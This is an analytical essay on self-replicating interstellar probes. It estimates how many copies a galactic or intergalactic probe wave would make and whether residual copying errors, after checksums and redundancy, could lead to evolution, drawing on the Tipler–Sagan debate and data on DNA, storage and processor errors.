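# How many copies a galactic probe wave makes, and whether any nonzero error rate leads to evolution

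## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. The first one reaches a star, mines an asteroid or comet, makes a few offspring and launches them towards other stars, where they do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. Nobody has built one. The attraction is that the sender pays only for the first generation and the number of probes then grows on its own. If every probe has a fan-out of two (that is, sends out two offspring), thirty-six generations of unimpeded doubling produce over a hundred billion probes.

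That also means a hundred billion chances for a copying error. Bacteria, oaks and people evolved from a common ancestor through a very long series of slightly imperfect copies, and scientists have argued since about 1980 over whether probes would evolve in the same way. One side holds that with so many copies, any error rate above zero must lead to evolving variants, while the other holds that engineers can make the rate so low that no error ever matters. Both positions depend on numbers, but neither side has provided many.

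### What a probe copies

Von Neumann's design has three working units and a tape that carries a coded description of the whole machine, called the blueprint. A building unit reads the blueprint and constructs what it describes, a copying unit duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a control unit makes the other two act in the right order. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicating machines, explains that the same tape has to be both interpreted and copied because a blueprint containing a full picture of itself would need a picture inside the picture, and so on without end. *Go Forth and Replicate* makes the same point with an architect's studio. The plans for the studio include plans for a photocopier, so the builders can put up the new studio, then photocopy the plans and leave the copy in it.

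A replication event is the making of one new probe, including both machine and blueprint, that can go on to make further probes. The effect of a fault depends on where in this process it occurs. If the building unit cuts a part badly, the new probe has a faulty body but a sound blueprint, so if it manages to reproduce, its offspring can be free of the fault. If the copying unit makes an error, the new probe works perfectly, because its parent built it from a sound blueprint, but it carries a faulty one. Rocha's lecture notes, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, illustrate this case, in which a change to the description produces altered offspring a generation later. A functional test of the new probe would miss the error, which only a check of the blueprint would reveal. Radiation can also damage the stored blueprint on the way between stars, and the probe then builds its offspring from the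 damaged version and passes that version on to them.

Von Neumann had an answer to one version of this worry. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), his original model kept two sets of instructions, one to build from and one to duplicate. Only one set is logically necessary, but he used two so that critics could not object that the instructions might be damaged during construction and never reach the offspring intact.

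### Tipler, Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist. *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the same history, quotes the main steps of his argument. Tipler wrote that any intelligent species engaged in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor", a machine that can build anything it has a description of, including itself. Once such a machine arrives at another star, "the entire resources of that solar system become available to the intelligent species" that developed it.

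Tipler gave more engineering details in a reply to his critics, which *Physics Today* printed in March 1982 in a letters feature, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. His probe had a payload of about a thousand tons, travelled at 30 kilometres a second, stopped in the outer part of the target system and took its raw material from small bodies there. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, puts published estimates of the time such probes would need to fill the galaxy at 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so the probes ought to be here by now. Nobody has found one, and Tipler concluded that nobody else is out there to send them.

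Two of the letters in *Physics Today* raised doubts about the reliability of the copying. Gregory Benford, of the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the machines would mutate "just as life does", because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction", and that cosmic rays would go on altering them. He imagined machines competing with their makers for raw materials, or a deranged one returning to destroy the biosphere. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that some machine would eventually cannibalise its fellows, since other probes are a rich and convenient store of materials. They thought the only real question was how long the safeguard against cannibalism would take to break down, because, on thermodynamic grounds, infallible self-repair would require infinite energy. If they are right, the error rate is above zero, but it could still be too low to matter in any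 number of copies the galaxy has room for. Neither letter includes an estimate of the rate.

Carl Sagan and William Newman shared this worry in their 1983 reply to Tipler, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In Wiley's summary, they held that no wise and cautious civilisation would build such probes, because a mutation might lead them to wipe out the homeworld, or to reproduce without limit and turn the matter of the galaxy into more probes, like a cancer. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites their paper for the scale of this runaway growth, which would produce about 10^47 probes over 150 generations. The probes would then consume one another. An orderly mission would make far fewer copies, roughly one per star by Wiley's count.

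Tipler had already addressed the objection in the paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. According to Wiley, he conceded that probes might mutate and then behave and reproduce in ways nobody intended. But he argued that a probe, unlike a living thing, would have a designer, who could build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley adds that these restrictions could be strict enough to stop any mutated copy from ever working, and that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole blueprint. If the blueprint has changed, the number almost always comes out different, and the new probe never starts. Both sides therefore accept that copying errors happen, but they disagree about whether a faulty copy can get through such checks.

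Wiley thinks the dispute persists because the two sides have different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman imagine a craft much like present-day probes, to which a civilisation slightly ahead of ours has recklessly added replication. Tipler imagines a probe with an intellect at least equal to a human's, which would recognise harmfully abnormal offspring. This difference may well explain why the dispute is so heated, but it settles less than Wiley supposes. The probe's intelligence adds another check on errors, perhaps a very good one, but it must be copied along with everything else and is therefore also subject to copying errors.

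The debate of the early 1980s produced no clear winner, as Ellery (2022) notes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, and it continues. In an October 2025 paper, Ellery agrees with Tipler on the engineering question. He argues that several layers of error-detecting and error-correcting codes, together with a cap on the number of generations, can prevent the mutations that would make probes diverge. He borrows the cap from the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide before it stops. He thinks the same measures answer Kowald's 2015 proposal that faults might accumulate down a line of probes in an "error catastrophe", in which the probes would decay rather than evolve into something more capable.

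Ellery also wants precision measurement and calibration to keep manufacturing accurate across generations. A probe uses its own measuring tools to make its offspring's, so a slight error in a length standard could pass from one generation to the next even if every blueprint is perfect. Ellery relies on his own earlier papers for the codes and the cap, and he gives no error rate for the claim. Without an error rate and a number of copies to compare it with, "prevents" is hard to assess.

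### What natural selection requires

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that they pass those differences to their offspring, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. When all three conditions hold, the better reproducers become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

*More Recent Developments* describes a simple example, a system named Tierra that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray's organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves inside a computer's memory. The copying was slightly noisy, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents and passed the differences on. Because memory and processor time were limited, faster and more efficient copiers took over. Small parasites also appeared, programs that could not copy themselves on their own and used their neighbours' code instead.

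The process stops if any one condition is missing. Probes with identical blueprints may have different scratches on their hulls, but their offspring do not inherit the scratches. A changed symbol in a part of the blueprint that no probe uses is inherited, but it does not affect how many offspring a probe has. Tipler's safeguard targets variation by stopping altered copies before they reproduce.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that complex forms will evolve, either. Nils Barricelli, who in 1953 became the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer, started with simulations on graph paper. Whole numbers copied themselves along a strip of squares, and a new number appeared wherever two copies landed in the same square. The numbers reproduced with heritable mutations. *From Idea to Reality* reports that the system could adapt to its surroundings and reach a stable state,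 and that this disappointed Barricelli, who complained that his numbers would never become "anything more complex than plain numbers". More elaborate forms appeared only after he changed the rules so that numbers needed each other to reproduce.

### Three questions and four quantities

The dispute over probes runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Will any copy ever be wrong, in a way that its offspring inherit and every check misses?
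- Will any such wrong copy work, and spread?
- Will a cumulative process of evolution follow, in which one change builds on another?

Benford's letter gives a reason to expect imperfect copies and moves within a sentence or two to machines with new motives. Sagan and Newman's argument requires a variant that works and spreads, but hardly any evolution, since one broken limit on reproduction would be enough. Chyba and Hand's 2005 argument, which Wiley discusses, requires a great deal of evolution, because they expect mutant probes to become predators, and perhaps a whole food web, and so to stall the expansion. Wiley answers that predators which arise behind the advancing front could not catch it, and Ellery that the numbers of predators and prey would oscillate and neither would die out. Neither reply addresses whether probes would evolve in the first place.

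Four quantities help to keep the questions apart:

- N, the copy count, is the total number of replication events in the whole history under consideration.
- u, the residual error rate, is the chance that one replication event yields a copy with an inheritable error that all checks have missed. It is a rate per probe, not per symbol of the blueprint, and an error that some check catches does not enter into it.
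- f, the viable fraction, is the share of those errors that give a viable variant: a copy that can still replicate, and whose error alters how it behaves or how fast it spreads.
- s, the selective advantage, is the proportional excess of a variant's offspring per generation over the original's. An s of 0.01 means 101 offspring where the original type leaves 100.

Nu is then the expected number of errors that get through, and Nuf is the expected number of viable variants. Each variant starts as a single probe, which can easily be lost to an accident. A variant becomes established when it escapes this early chance loss, after which its numbers grow predictably. In a population of steady size, a variant with a small advantage s has a chance of establishment roughly proportional to s, so the number of variants that become established is roughly proportional to N × u × f × s. While the probes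 are still multiplying freely, s matters less, because even a variant with no advantage has a fair chance of leaving descendants.

The answer varies widely with N, u and f, as some invented values show. If N = 10^11, u = 10^-9 and f = 10^-3, about a hundred wrong copies go undetected, but the expected number of viable variants is 0.1, so most likely there are none. If u is 10^-15 instead, the expected number of errors is one in ten thousand, so very probably no copy is ever wrong, even though the error rate is not zero. If u is 10^-9 but N is 10^20, the expected number of viable variants is a hundred million. Neither u nor N alone is therefore enough to distinguish these cases.

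The product also doesn't show how long selection can act. That depends on lineage depth, the number of successive copyings between the first probe and a given descendant, which can grow far more slowly than N. With unimpeded doubling, N passes 10^11 at a depth of only thirty-six. Over that many generations, a variant with an s of 0.01 increases its numbers relative to the original by a factor of about 1.4, far too little to take over if it began as one probe among millions. For useful changes to accumulate, a second would have to arise among the variant's descendants while they were still copying themselves. A mission could therefore make a huge number of copies and still be brief in evolutionary terms, unless the probes keep replacing themselves after the galaxy is full. Ellery's cap on generations limits lineage depth, so it would limit evolution even if it did not lower u.

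## How many copies an expanding probe population makes

The copy count N depends mostly on what the probes do after they arrive. If they leave one machine at each star in the galaxy, N is about 10^11. If they go on to other galaxies and turn planets into more probes, N can pass 10^60. Most of that range comes from the designers' choices, and very little from uncertainty about the number of stars.

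### One probe per star

The simplest mission leaves a single probe at every star. Every probe except the first is built by another probe, so a mission with N probes requires N − 1 replications, however many copies each probe makes. Wiley therefore puts the number of replications in a galactic mission at about 100 billion, the number of stars, and thinks this is right to within an order of magnitude. He considers this number modest because a human body undergoes about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the Milky Way 2.5 × 10^11 stars, which raises N by a factor of 2.5.

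Ellery argues that the mission would visit nearly every star in the galaxy's disc. Probes need raw materials, and he argues that a star with a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements will do, which the vast majority of disc stars have. A mission that kept to the galactic habitable zone, the ring of the galaxy where conditions have suited the evolution of life, would make about twenty times fewer copies. Ellery counts about 1.2 × 10^10 stars in that zone.

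Losses, by contrast, increase N. If half the probes are lost in flight, each star reached requires an average of two replication events instead of one. Both count toward N because the lost probe was a working copy when it left, although any error it carried is not passed on.

Wiley also estimates how many missions may have taken place in the galaxy. He assumes that between 10^5 and 10^10 societies have arisen, counting colonies, that at least a tenth of them launch probes, that each of those runs one to ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the stars. Multiplying the low values gives 100 probes per star, and multiplying the high values gives 10^11. He presents the result as absurd, to show how badly it fits with an empty solar system. Taken at face value, it implies 10^13 to 10^22 replications in one galaxy. Those probes would have many different designers and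 blueprints, though, so the count for a single mission is a better guide to whether any one design would evolve.

### Every galaxy within reach

Tipler suggested in 1980 that probes should by now have filled the galaxy and most of the universe. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out that Tipler never did the calculation with cosmic expansion included. Space between galaxies stretches while a probe is in flight, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for the probe ever to reach them.

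Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how far a probe launched today could ever travel. At half the speed of light it can reach galaxies that are now up to 1.24 billion parsecs away (a parsec is 3.26 light-years), and at 99% of light speed, 4.09 billion. The number of galaxies grows with the cube of the distance, so a little over three times the range brings in about thirty-six times as many. Multiplying by 2.5 × 10^11 stars per galaxy gives the number of systems:

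- At 50% of light speed, 1.16 × 10^8 galaxies contain 2.9 × 10^19 systems.
- At 80%, 7.62 × 10^8 galaxies contain 1.9 × 10^20 systems.
- At 99%, 4.13 × 10^9 galaxies contain 1.0 × 10^21 systems.

The Milky Way's star count is a reasonable approximation of the average galaxy's. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe contains 5 × 10^22 stars and 1.7 × 10^11 bright galaxies, or about 2.9 × 10^11 stars per galaxy.

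They also allow for probes lost to dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be sent to the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and round this up to 40 for every galaxy. At the two lower speeds, they assume two probes per galaxy. Forty probes for each of 4.13 billion galaxies is 1.65 × 10^11 launches, which is about as many copies as a single-galaxy mission makes but negligible beside 10^21. N would rise noticeably only if every star also needed forty probes, which would make it 4 × 10^22.

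Kipping's recent calculation gives a smaller number because he asks how far waves of probes could have spread by now. According to *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, he finds that waves moving at a tenth of light speed would already have filled half the universe if one had started for every 240,000 galaxies. Near light speed, one for every billion galaxies would be enough. The average wave would then have covered 120,000 galaxies in the slow case and 500 million in the fast one. Kipping's figures imply 10^11 stars per galaxy, which gives about 10^16 copies per slow wave and 5 × 10^19 per fast one.

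These figures depend on when the waves could begin. Kipping's main case assumes a start 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. With a start at 4.5 billion years, one slow wave per million galaxies is enough, and each makes about 5 × 10^16 copies. His model omits mutation, which he lists as a refinement others might add. Still, it shows that a wave would reach 10^21 copies only in the distant future, and that a slow wave launched billions of years ago would so far have made tens of thousands of times fewer.

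### Replicators inside each system

One probe per system is a minimum. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs a great deal of energy at the launch site, so machines take a planet apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the star. Their example is Mercury, which has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg. One square kilometre of solar panels on the surface powers the first digging. The machines turn the material into collectors in orbit, which beam energy back for more digging. Dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

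The number of collectors grows exponentially, but a mirror cannot build another mirror and carries no blueprint, so even a trillion of them add nothing to N. The machines that dig and manufacture may add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a 500-ton factory can process its own weight of rock every day. Clearing Mercury in four years would then take about 4.5 × 10^14 factories. All of them count toward N if they copied themselves, but none do if one central plant built them all and they could not build more factories.

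N is much larger if the probes turn the planet itself into replicators. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures can be used to calculate N for this case, though they don't propose it. They settle on 30 grams for a replicator, partly because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can build an oak. Their upper limit is the 500-ton replicator of a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Their lower limit is a molecular assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, which Freitas designed with Ralph Merkle. Dividing Mercury's mass by the mass of one replicator gives the copies per system, and multiplying by 10^21 systems gives the total.

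| Replicator | Mass of one unit | Units from one Mercury | Units in 10^21 systems | Doublings to use up one Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's 1980 design | 500 tons | 7 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^38 | 59 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's model | 30 g | 10^25 | 10^46 | 83 |
| *E. coli*, a common bacterium | 5 × 10^-16 kg | 7 × 10^38 | 7 × 10^59 | 129 |
| Merkle–Freitas assembler | 3.9 × 10^-18 kg | 8 × 10^40 | 10^62 | 136 |

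The last row is a limit rather than a forecast, because Armstrong and Sandberg concede that there is at present no engineering route to so small an assembler. Bacteria are replicators of nearly that size, but they live in water with food dissolved in it, and a probe has to start from bare rock. Ellery, who discusses proposals for probes weighing billionths or trillionths of a gram, thinks large machines are more feasible for humans in the near term. Machine size is therefore the biggest single unknown in N, accounting for twenty-three orders of magnitude in the table, while launch speed accounts for less than two.

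These units count only if each one contains the whole blueprint and the tools to carry it out. A designer worried about copying errors has good reason to build most of them without one or the other. In the extreme case, a factory ship travels from star to star and builds probes that cannot replicate at all. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, credits this idea to Alex Tolley, who had commented on his earlier article. If the ship never builds another ship, N is zero, however many stars its probes reach.

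Marinko, a metallurgist, argues that a probe probably cannot make all of its parts from local materials and must carry the rest, which he calls vitamins. He sees the factory ship as a concession to this argument. He says that dividing the stock of vitamins by the amount each copy needs gives the number of generations a mission can have. That is correct if each probe makes only one copy. If each probe makes two and splits the stock between them, the same division gives the total number of copies, so a stock for 1,000 copies runs out after about nine generations.

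If Tipler's whole thousand-ton payload consisted of vitamins, the parts that probes cannot make themselves, a mission to 2.5 × 10^11 stars would have only four milligrams for each probe. Probes can therefore reach galaxy-wide numbers only if they can make very nearly everything they are built from.

### Where the figure of 10^47 comes from

Ellery takes the figure of 10^47 probes in 150 generations from Sagan and Newman, and its origin differs from that of the similar total for 30-gram replicators in the table. *Cosmological thinking* (2010), which recounts the same dispute, presents their claim as one about mass: if growth were exponential, a single probe could turn the entire galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. Spread over 150 generations, that is about 13,000 years per generation.

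The arithmetic is only roughly consistent. Doubling 150 times gives 1.4 × 10^45, about one-seventieth of 10^47. Reaching 10^47 takes about 156 doublings, or 150 generations in which the population grows by a factor of 2.06 each time. The probes would also have to be tiny. If the galaxy's stars have the mass of 2.5 × 10^11 Suns, dividing that mass among 10^47 probes leaves about five milligrams for each. The same mass would make only 5 × 10^35 probes weighing a thousand tons each.

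Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman also assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. Their figure is for probes that have consumed everything, including stars, so it can't be used to estimate how many copies a mission that worked as intended would make.

### Replacing worn-out machines

Machines wear out, so a long mission has to replace them. If every probe builds its successor once in 1,000 years and the process continues for 10^13 years, roughly as long as the smallest stars shine, each original probe is followed by a line of 10^10 replacements. This multiplies any of the counts above by 10^10. Keeping one probe at every star in a single galaxy then takes about 10^21 replications, as many as putting one probe at every star in the reachable universe without replacing any. For the reachable universe, the count becomes 10^31, or 10^56 if each system has 30-gram units with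 the total mass of Mercury. A star like the Sun lasts only about 10^10 years, which allows 10^7 replacements.

Maintenance counts as replication only when the old probe builds a complete new one, including a copy of the blueprint, that can build others in turn. Swapping a worn bearing or restoring a damaged memory chip from a backup makes no new probe. A designer could therefore keep N down by repairing probes part by part, although a blueprint that stays in service for billions of years needs its own protection.

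### Lineage depth

Lineage depth can stay small while N becomes very large. Armstrong and Sandberg's mission is the clearest example. The home system launches probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrives builds a Dyson swarm and launches copies at nearly every star in its galaxy at about the same time. They conclude that two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star. This produces about 10^21 copies, and almost none of them are more than three copyings from the original.

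If every probe has b offspring, d generations produce about b^d probes, so reaching N star systems takes at least about log N / log b generations. For one galaxy of 2.5 × 10^11 stars, that is 38 generations with two offspring per probe and 11 or 12 with ten. For 10^21 systems, it is 70 generations with two offspring and 21 with ten.

A probe population that grows by doubling can spread very slowly and still have few copyings between the first probe and a typical later one. In a 2022 paper, Greg Matloff imagined probes that cross to another star only when it passes within about a light-year, which for a star like the Sun happens every half-million years. Centauri Dreams reports his result as 68.7 billion occupied systems after 18 million years, or 36 doublings. The older probes stay where they are and launch again at the next opportunity. Each doubling therefore adds a copying to the lineage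 of the new probes but not to that of the old ones, and the typical probe is 18 copyings from the first.

Short hops give much greater depth. If probes fly only to neighbouring stars, those in the interior soon find every neighbour occupied, and only those at the edge can keep spreading. The population then stops doubling each generation, and the number of generations depends on distance. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so hops of ten light-years mean a depth of order 10^4. N hardly changes, because each star still gets one probe.

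Copying within a system also adds depth. Turning Mercury into 30-gram replicators takes 83 doublings, so if the probes that leave always come from the last generation made there, a lineage that passes through three such systems goes through about 250 copyings. Replacement can add far more. If each machine copies its blueprint from its predecessor, 10^10 replacements add 10^10 to the depth. If the machines at each star instead build every replacement from a master blueprint kept there, the number of replication events is the same, but each new machine is only one copying away from the master.

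### Why N and depth answer different questions

Each replication is a separate chance of an error, so the chance that an error occurs somewhere in the population depends on N. A single probe accumulates errors only through the replications in its own lineage. If that lineage is d replications deep, the expected number of errors in the probe's ancestry is d × u.

Many errors can occur across the population even when a given probe is very unlikely to have two in its ancestry. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate u is 10^-15 per copying and that there are 10^21 probes. About a million errors then occur across the population. The chance that a given probe has two errors in its ancestry is roughly u squared times d(d − 1)/2, the number of pairs among the d copyings that led to it.

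A depth of 3 gives three pairs and an expected 3 × 10^-9 probes with two errors, so there are almost certainly none. At a depth of 10^4 the expected number is 0.05. A depth of 10^10 would require offspring to keep replacing their parents over the lifetime of the smallest stars, and about 5 × 10^10 of the probes existing at that point would carry two errors. The calculation leaves out selection, which would change the numbers if an error helped or harmed its carrier.

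The shape of the tree also determines how many errors can be passed on. With a fan-out of two, half the probes belong to the last generation. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme nearly all do, since only the 4 billion or so that arrive first in their galaxies need to copy themselves. An error in a last-generation probe can be passed on only if that probe later copies itself, for example to replace a worn-out machine.

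### A physical ceiling

Physics sets a very high upper limit on N. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can pass from one distinguishable state to another. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd multiplied this maximum rate per unit of energy by the energy in the observable universe and the time since the Big Bang, and concluded that at most about 10^120 elementary operations can have taken place. Copying a bit takes at least one operation. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain take up 100 terabytes, or about 10^15 bits. A blueprint of that size can have been copied no more than 10^105 times.

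An upper limit on future copies has to cover a smaller region and a longer time. Only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe are within reach, but the smallest stars will shine for several hundred times the universe's present age. The more important difference is that probes need usable energy, which is finite. Matter from old machines can be reused in new ones, but starlight that has turned into waste heat can't be reused. The future limit is therefore the total usable energy divided by the energy needed to make one copy.

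Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow a rough estimate of how many copies stellar energy could build. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or about 10^44 joules over ten billion years, and small stars emit a broadly similar total over much longer lives. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider the energy needed to break chemical bonds comparable. At ten megajoules per kilogram of finished machine, one star can power the construction of about 10^37 kg of machinery, provided the builders keep recycling the material. Across 10^21 systems, that comes to 4 × 10^59 replicators of 30 grams, or 3 × 10^75 molecular assemblers. Probes that could convert a star's whole mass into energy would have about 1,500 times as much energy available.

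## How often a copy is wrong and nobody notices

Engineers quote error rates per bit, while the residual error rate u applies to a whole probe. A blueprint has so many bits that even a tiny error rate per bit can spoil a large share of the copies. In theory, spare copies of the blueprint and error checks can make u as low as anyone wants. But real computers have higher error rates than the formulas predict, and checking the blueprint doesn't catch faults in the machinery that builds the offspring.

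### From one bit to a whole blueprint

Let p be the chance that a bit of the blueprint is right in the parent but wrong in the offspring, and let L be the number of bits. Each bit comes through correctly with probability 1 − p. If errors strike the bits independently, the whole blueprint comes through with probability (1 − p)^L, so without any checks

u = 1 − (1 − p)^L

When pL is much smaller than 1, this is very nearly pL. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on keeping self-replicating lunar machines under control, uses the version geneticists prefer, in which the share of perfect copies is e^(−pL).

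A blueprint of 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte, is a reasonable example. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that a wide range of replicators, including software and living things, can be described in no more than 10^2 to 10^12 bits. The human genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, and the 2003 version of Windows took up about 2.4 × 10^10. With p = 10^-15, u is 10^-5, or one bad copy in 100,000. With p = 10^-9, the average copy has ten wrong bits, and only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect.

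Ellery and Eiben describe 10^-6 as a typical bit error rate for spacecraft communications, 10^-9 as routinely achievable in space systems and 10^-15 as desirable. Their target of 10^-15 allows for a population of up to a million machines. They note that the required rate also depends on the length of the blueprint, but they leave length out of their calculation. If the blueprint were 10^10 bits long, about ten of a million unchecked copies made at their target rate would contain errors.

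Intelligence makes the blueprint much longer. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate a human brain at 10^15 bits. With p = 10^-15, pL is then 1, and 63% of unchecked copies contain at least one error. Wiley relies on a brilliant probe to recognise its faulty offspring, but a mind of that size would have 100,000 times as many bits to miscopy as the gigabyte blueprint.

### Spare copies and checks

Suppose a probe carries k copies of its blueprint and accepts a bit only when all of them agree. A wrong bit gets through only if every copy has failed at the same place. If the copies fail independently, each with chance p, the chance of this is about

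p^k

If each copy gets a given bit wrong with probability p = 10^-6, the chance that all three copies get it wrong is 10^-18, or about 10^-8 for at least one such error in the 10^10-bit blueprint. The copies will disagree in about 30,000 places, and the probe has to go back and resolve each one. Spacecraft often avoid this by taking a majority vote. Two wrong copies out of three are then enough to produce a wrong bit, which has a chance of about 3p^2, so about 3% of blueprints contain an error. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, on the model of the Space Shuttle's five computers. A majority of five is wrong only when at least three copies fail at the same bit, which reduces the chance of a faulty blueprint to about 10^-7.

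A checksum works differently, because it covers the whole blueprint at once. If the check has b bits and the corruption is random, the altered blueprint is equally likely to produce any of 2^b values. The chance that it happens to produce the right one is

2^-b

A wrong copy has about a one in four billion chance of passing a 32-bit check, and about a one in 2 × 10^19 chance of passing a 64-bit check. An error goes undetected only if the copy is wrong and also passes the check, so an initial error rate of 10^-5 with a 64-bit check gives an undetected error rate, u, of about 5 × 10^-25. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a machine that fails the check may also mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. A designer who knows how many copies the mission will make can choose the number of check bits, b, accordingly.

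Because k and b are exponents, a little more redundancy greatly improves accuracy. Ellery and Eiben cite work showing that the resources a replicator needs for error correction grow linearly while its error rate falls exponentially. They add that a designer can reach any error rate by nesting codes inside one another, though this takes more memory. The standard for spacecraft telemetry already nests two codes. One of them, a Reed–Solomon code, handles bursts of damage and can repair up to 16 bad bytes in a block of 255. This is the engineering side's best argument, and its mathematics is correct.

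Both formulas assume that errors are random and independent. One fault that damages all the copies, or the checker as well, can undo most of the gain. If a processor corrupts the blueprint before computing the checksum, the checksum matches the corrupted version and the check misses the error. The probe needs to compare every copy with a value that its designers computed at home and that each generation passes on unchanged. If that value gets damaged, the probe will reject good copies, which wastes material but doesn't produce a variant.

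### How accurately cells copy DNA

Ellery and Eiben give the average copying error rate of human DNA as about 10^-8 per base (one letter of the genetic code). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the same figure in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) and specifies that it is per generation, which includes many cell divisions. The usual estimate for a single round of copying, after proofreading and repair, is 10^-9 to 10^-10 per base.

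One set of human chromosomes has about 3 × 10^9 bases, so each round of copying leaves between 0.3 and 3 errors on average. Between 25% and 95% of the copies contain at least one error, which is a very poor rate by engineering standards.

This weakens one of Wiley's arguments. He points out that many people never develop a malignant tumour despite the enormous number of cell divisions in a human body. He says that even without engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe in a galactic mission should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk. But cells avoid cancer because most of their copying errors do no harm and the body repairs or kills many potentially dangerous cells, not because they copy accurately. The comparison may be evidence about the viable fraction f, but it gives no reason to expect a low u.

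### Stored data

Wiley's other argument is from computers. A bit in ordinary memory is a small electric charge that leaks away, so every computer has to keep restoring billions of them. Yet Wiley says the worldwide rate of memory errors that nobody detects or corrects is "negligible". He thinks copying and transmitting files is just as reliable, but he doesn't give a figure for either.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, tested its file storage in 2007. Over six months, a program wrote about 97 petabytes (97 million gigabytes) and read the files back. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that 128 megabytes, about 1.2 × 10^-9 of the data, were permanently corrupted. *Keeping Bits Safe* notes that most of these systems already had redundant disks. If p were 1.2 × 10^-9, a 10^10-bit blueprint would have an average of twelve wrong bits.

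Some copies could still have been good. CERN detected 500 errors on 100 of its 3,000 machines. When errors cluster like this, a few copies contain most of them, and the formula for u overstates how many copies are wrong.

The storage company NetApp collected a larger sample, from 1.5 million disk drives over 41 months. It recorded more than 400,000 silent corruptions, and *Keeping Bits Safe* reports that more than 30,000 of them, about one in thirteen, were found only when the system was restoring data from its redundant disks. The 2^-b rate, about one in four billion for a 32-bit check, is far lower because it is only the chance that a check passes bad data when it runs. A check can't catch corruption in data that nobody has read yet.

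A probe in flight has the same problem for much longer. At CERN's rate, a single copy of a 10^10-bit blueprint that was never checked or repaired would accumulate about 240,000 wrong bits in 10,000 years. Probe memory might be far better than a 2007 disk array, but the probe would still need to keep reading its copies and repairing one from another. p has to account for any damage that remains after these repairs.

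*Keeping Bits Safe* also shows how hard it is to prove that storage is good enough. For a petabyte to have an even chance of surviving a century with every bit intact, each bit must have a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test this, an engineer could fill a thousand such systems, wait a year and expect about five flipped bits. The u of 5 × 10^-25 for a checked blueprint is far too small for any test to measure, so it can only be calculated.

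### Silent processor faults

For memory itself, the available evidence supports Wiley. In 2009 Bianca Schroeder and others published a large field study of memory errors in Google's servers, but they could count only errors that the hardware detected. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced silent errors at the Chinese company ByteDance to their sources. In the cases they studied, the errors came from the processors and not from the memory, which has error-correcting codes.

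Meta (2025) defines a silent error as one in which hardware miscomputes without leaving a detectable trace, so software goes on to use the wrong result. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper by Google engineers led by Peter Hochschild, drew attention to the problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven types of machine. The industry expected at most 500 chips per million to pass testing with a defect of any kind, but Google found about 5,000.

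Mitra and colleagues found that the bad chips produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every fifty days. Even at that rate, a fleet of a million chips would produce a wrong result roughly every seventy minutes if nobody removed the bad ones, which is hard to call negligible. Wiley may be right about memory, but he goes too far when he treats it as typical of engineered data handling.

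Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, explain why processors are the weak point. Designers can protect a chip's memory with error-correcting codes at little overhead, but codes in the arithmetic units would slow the chip down, so those units usually have little or no protection. They also say that no public data exist on how often silent faults corrupt a program's output across a large fleet of processors.

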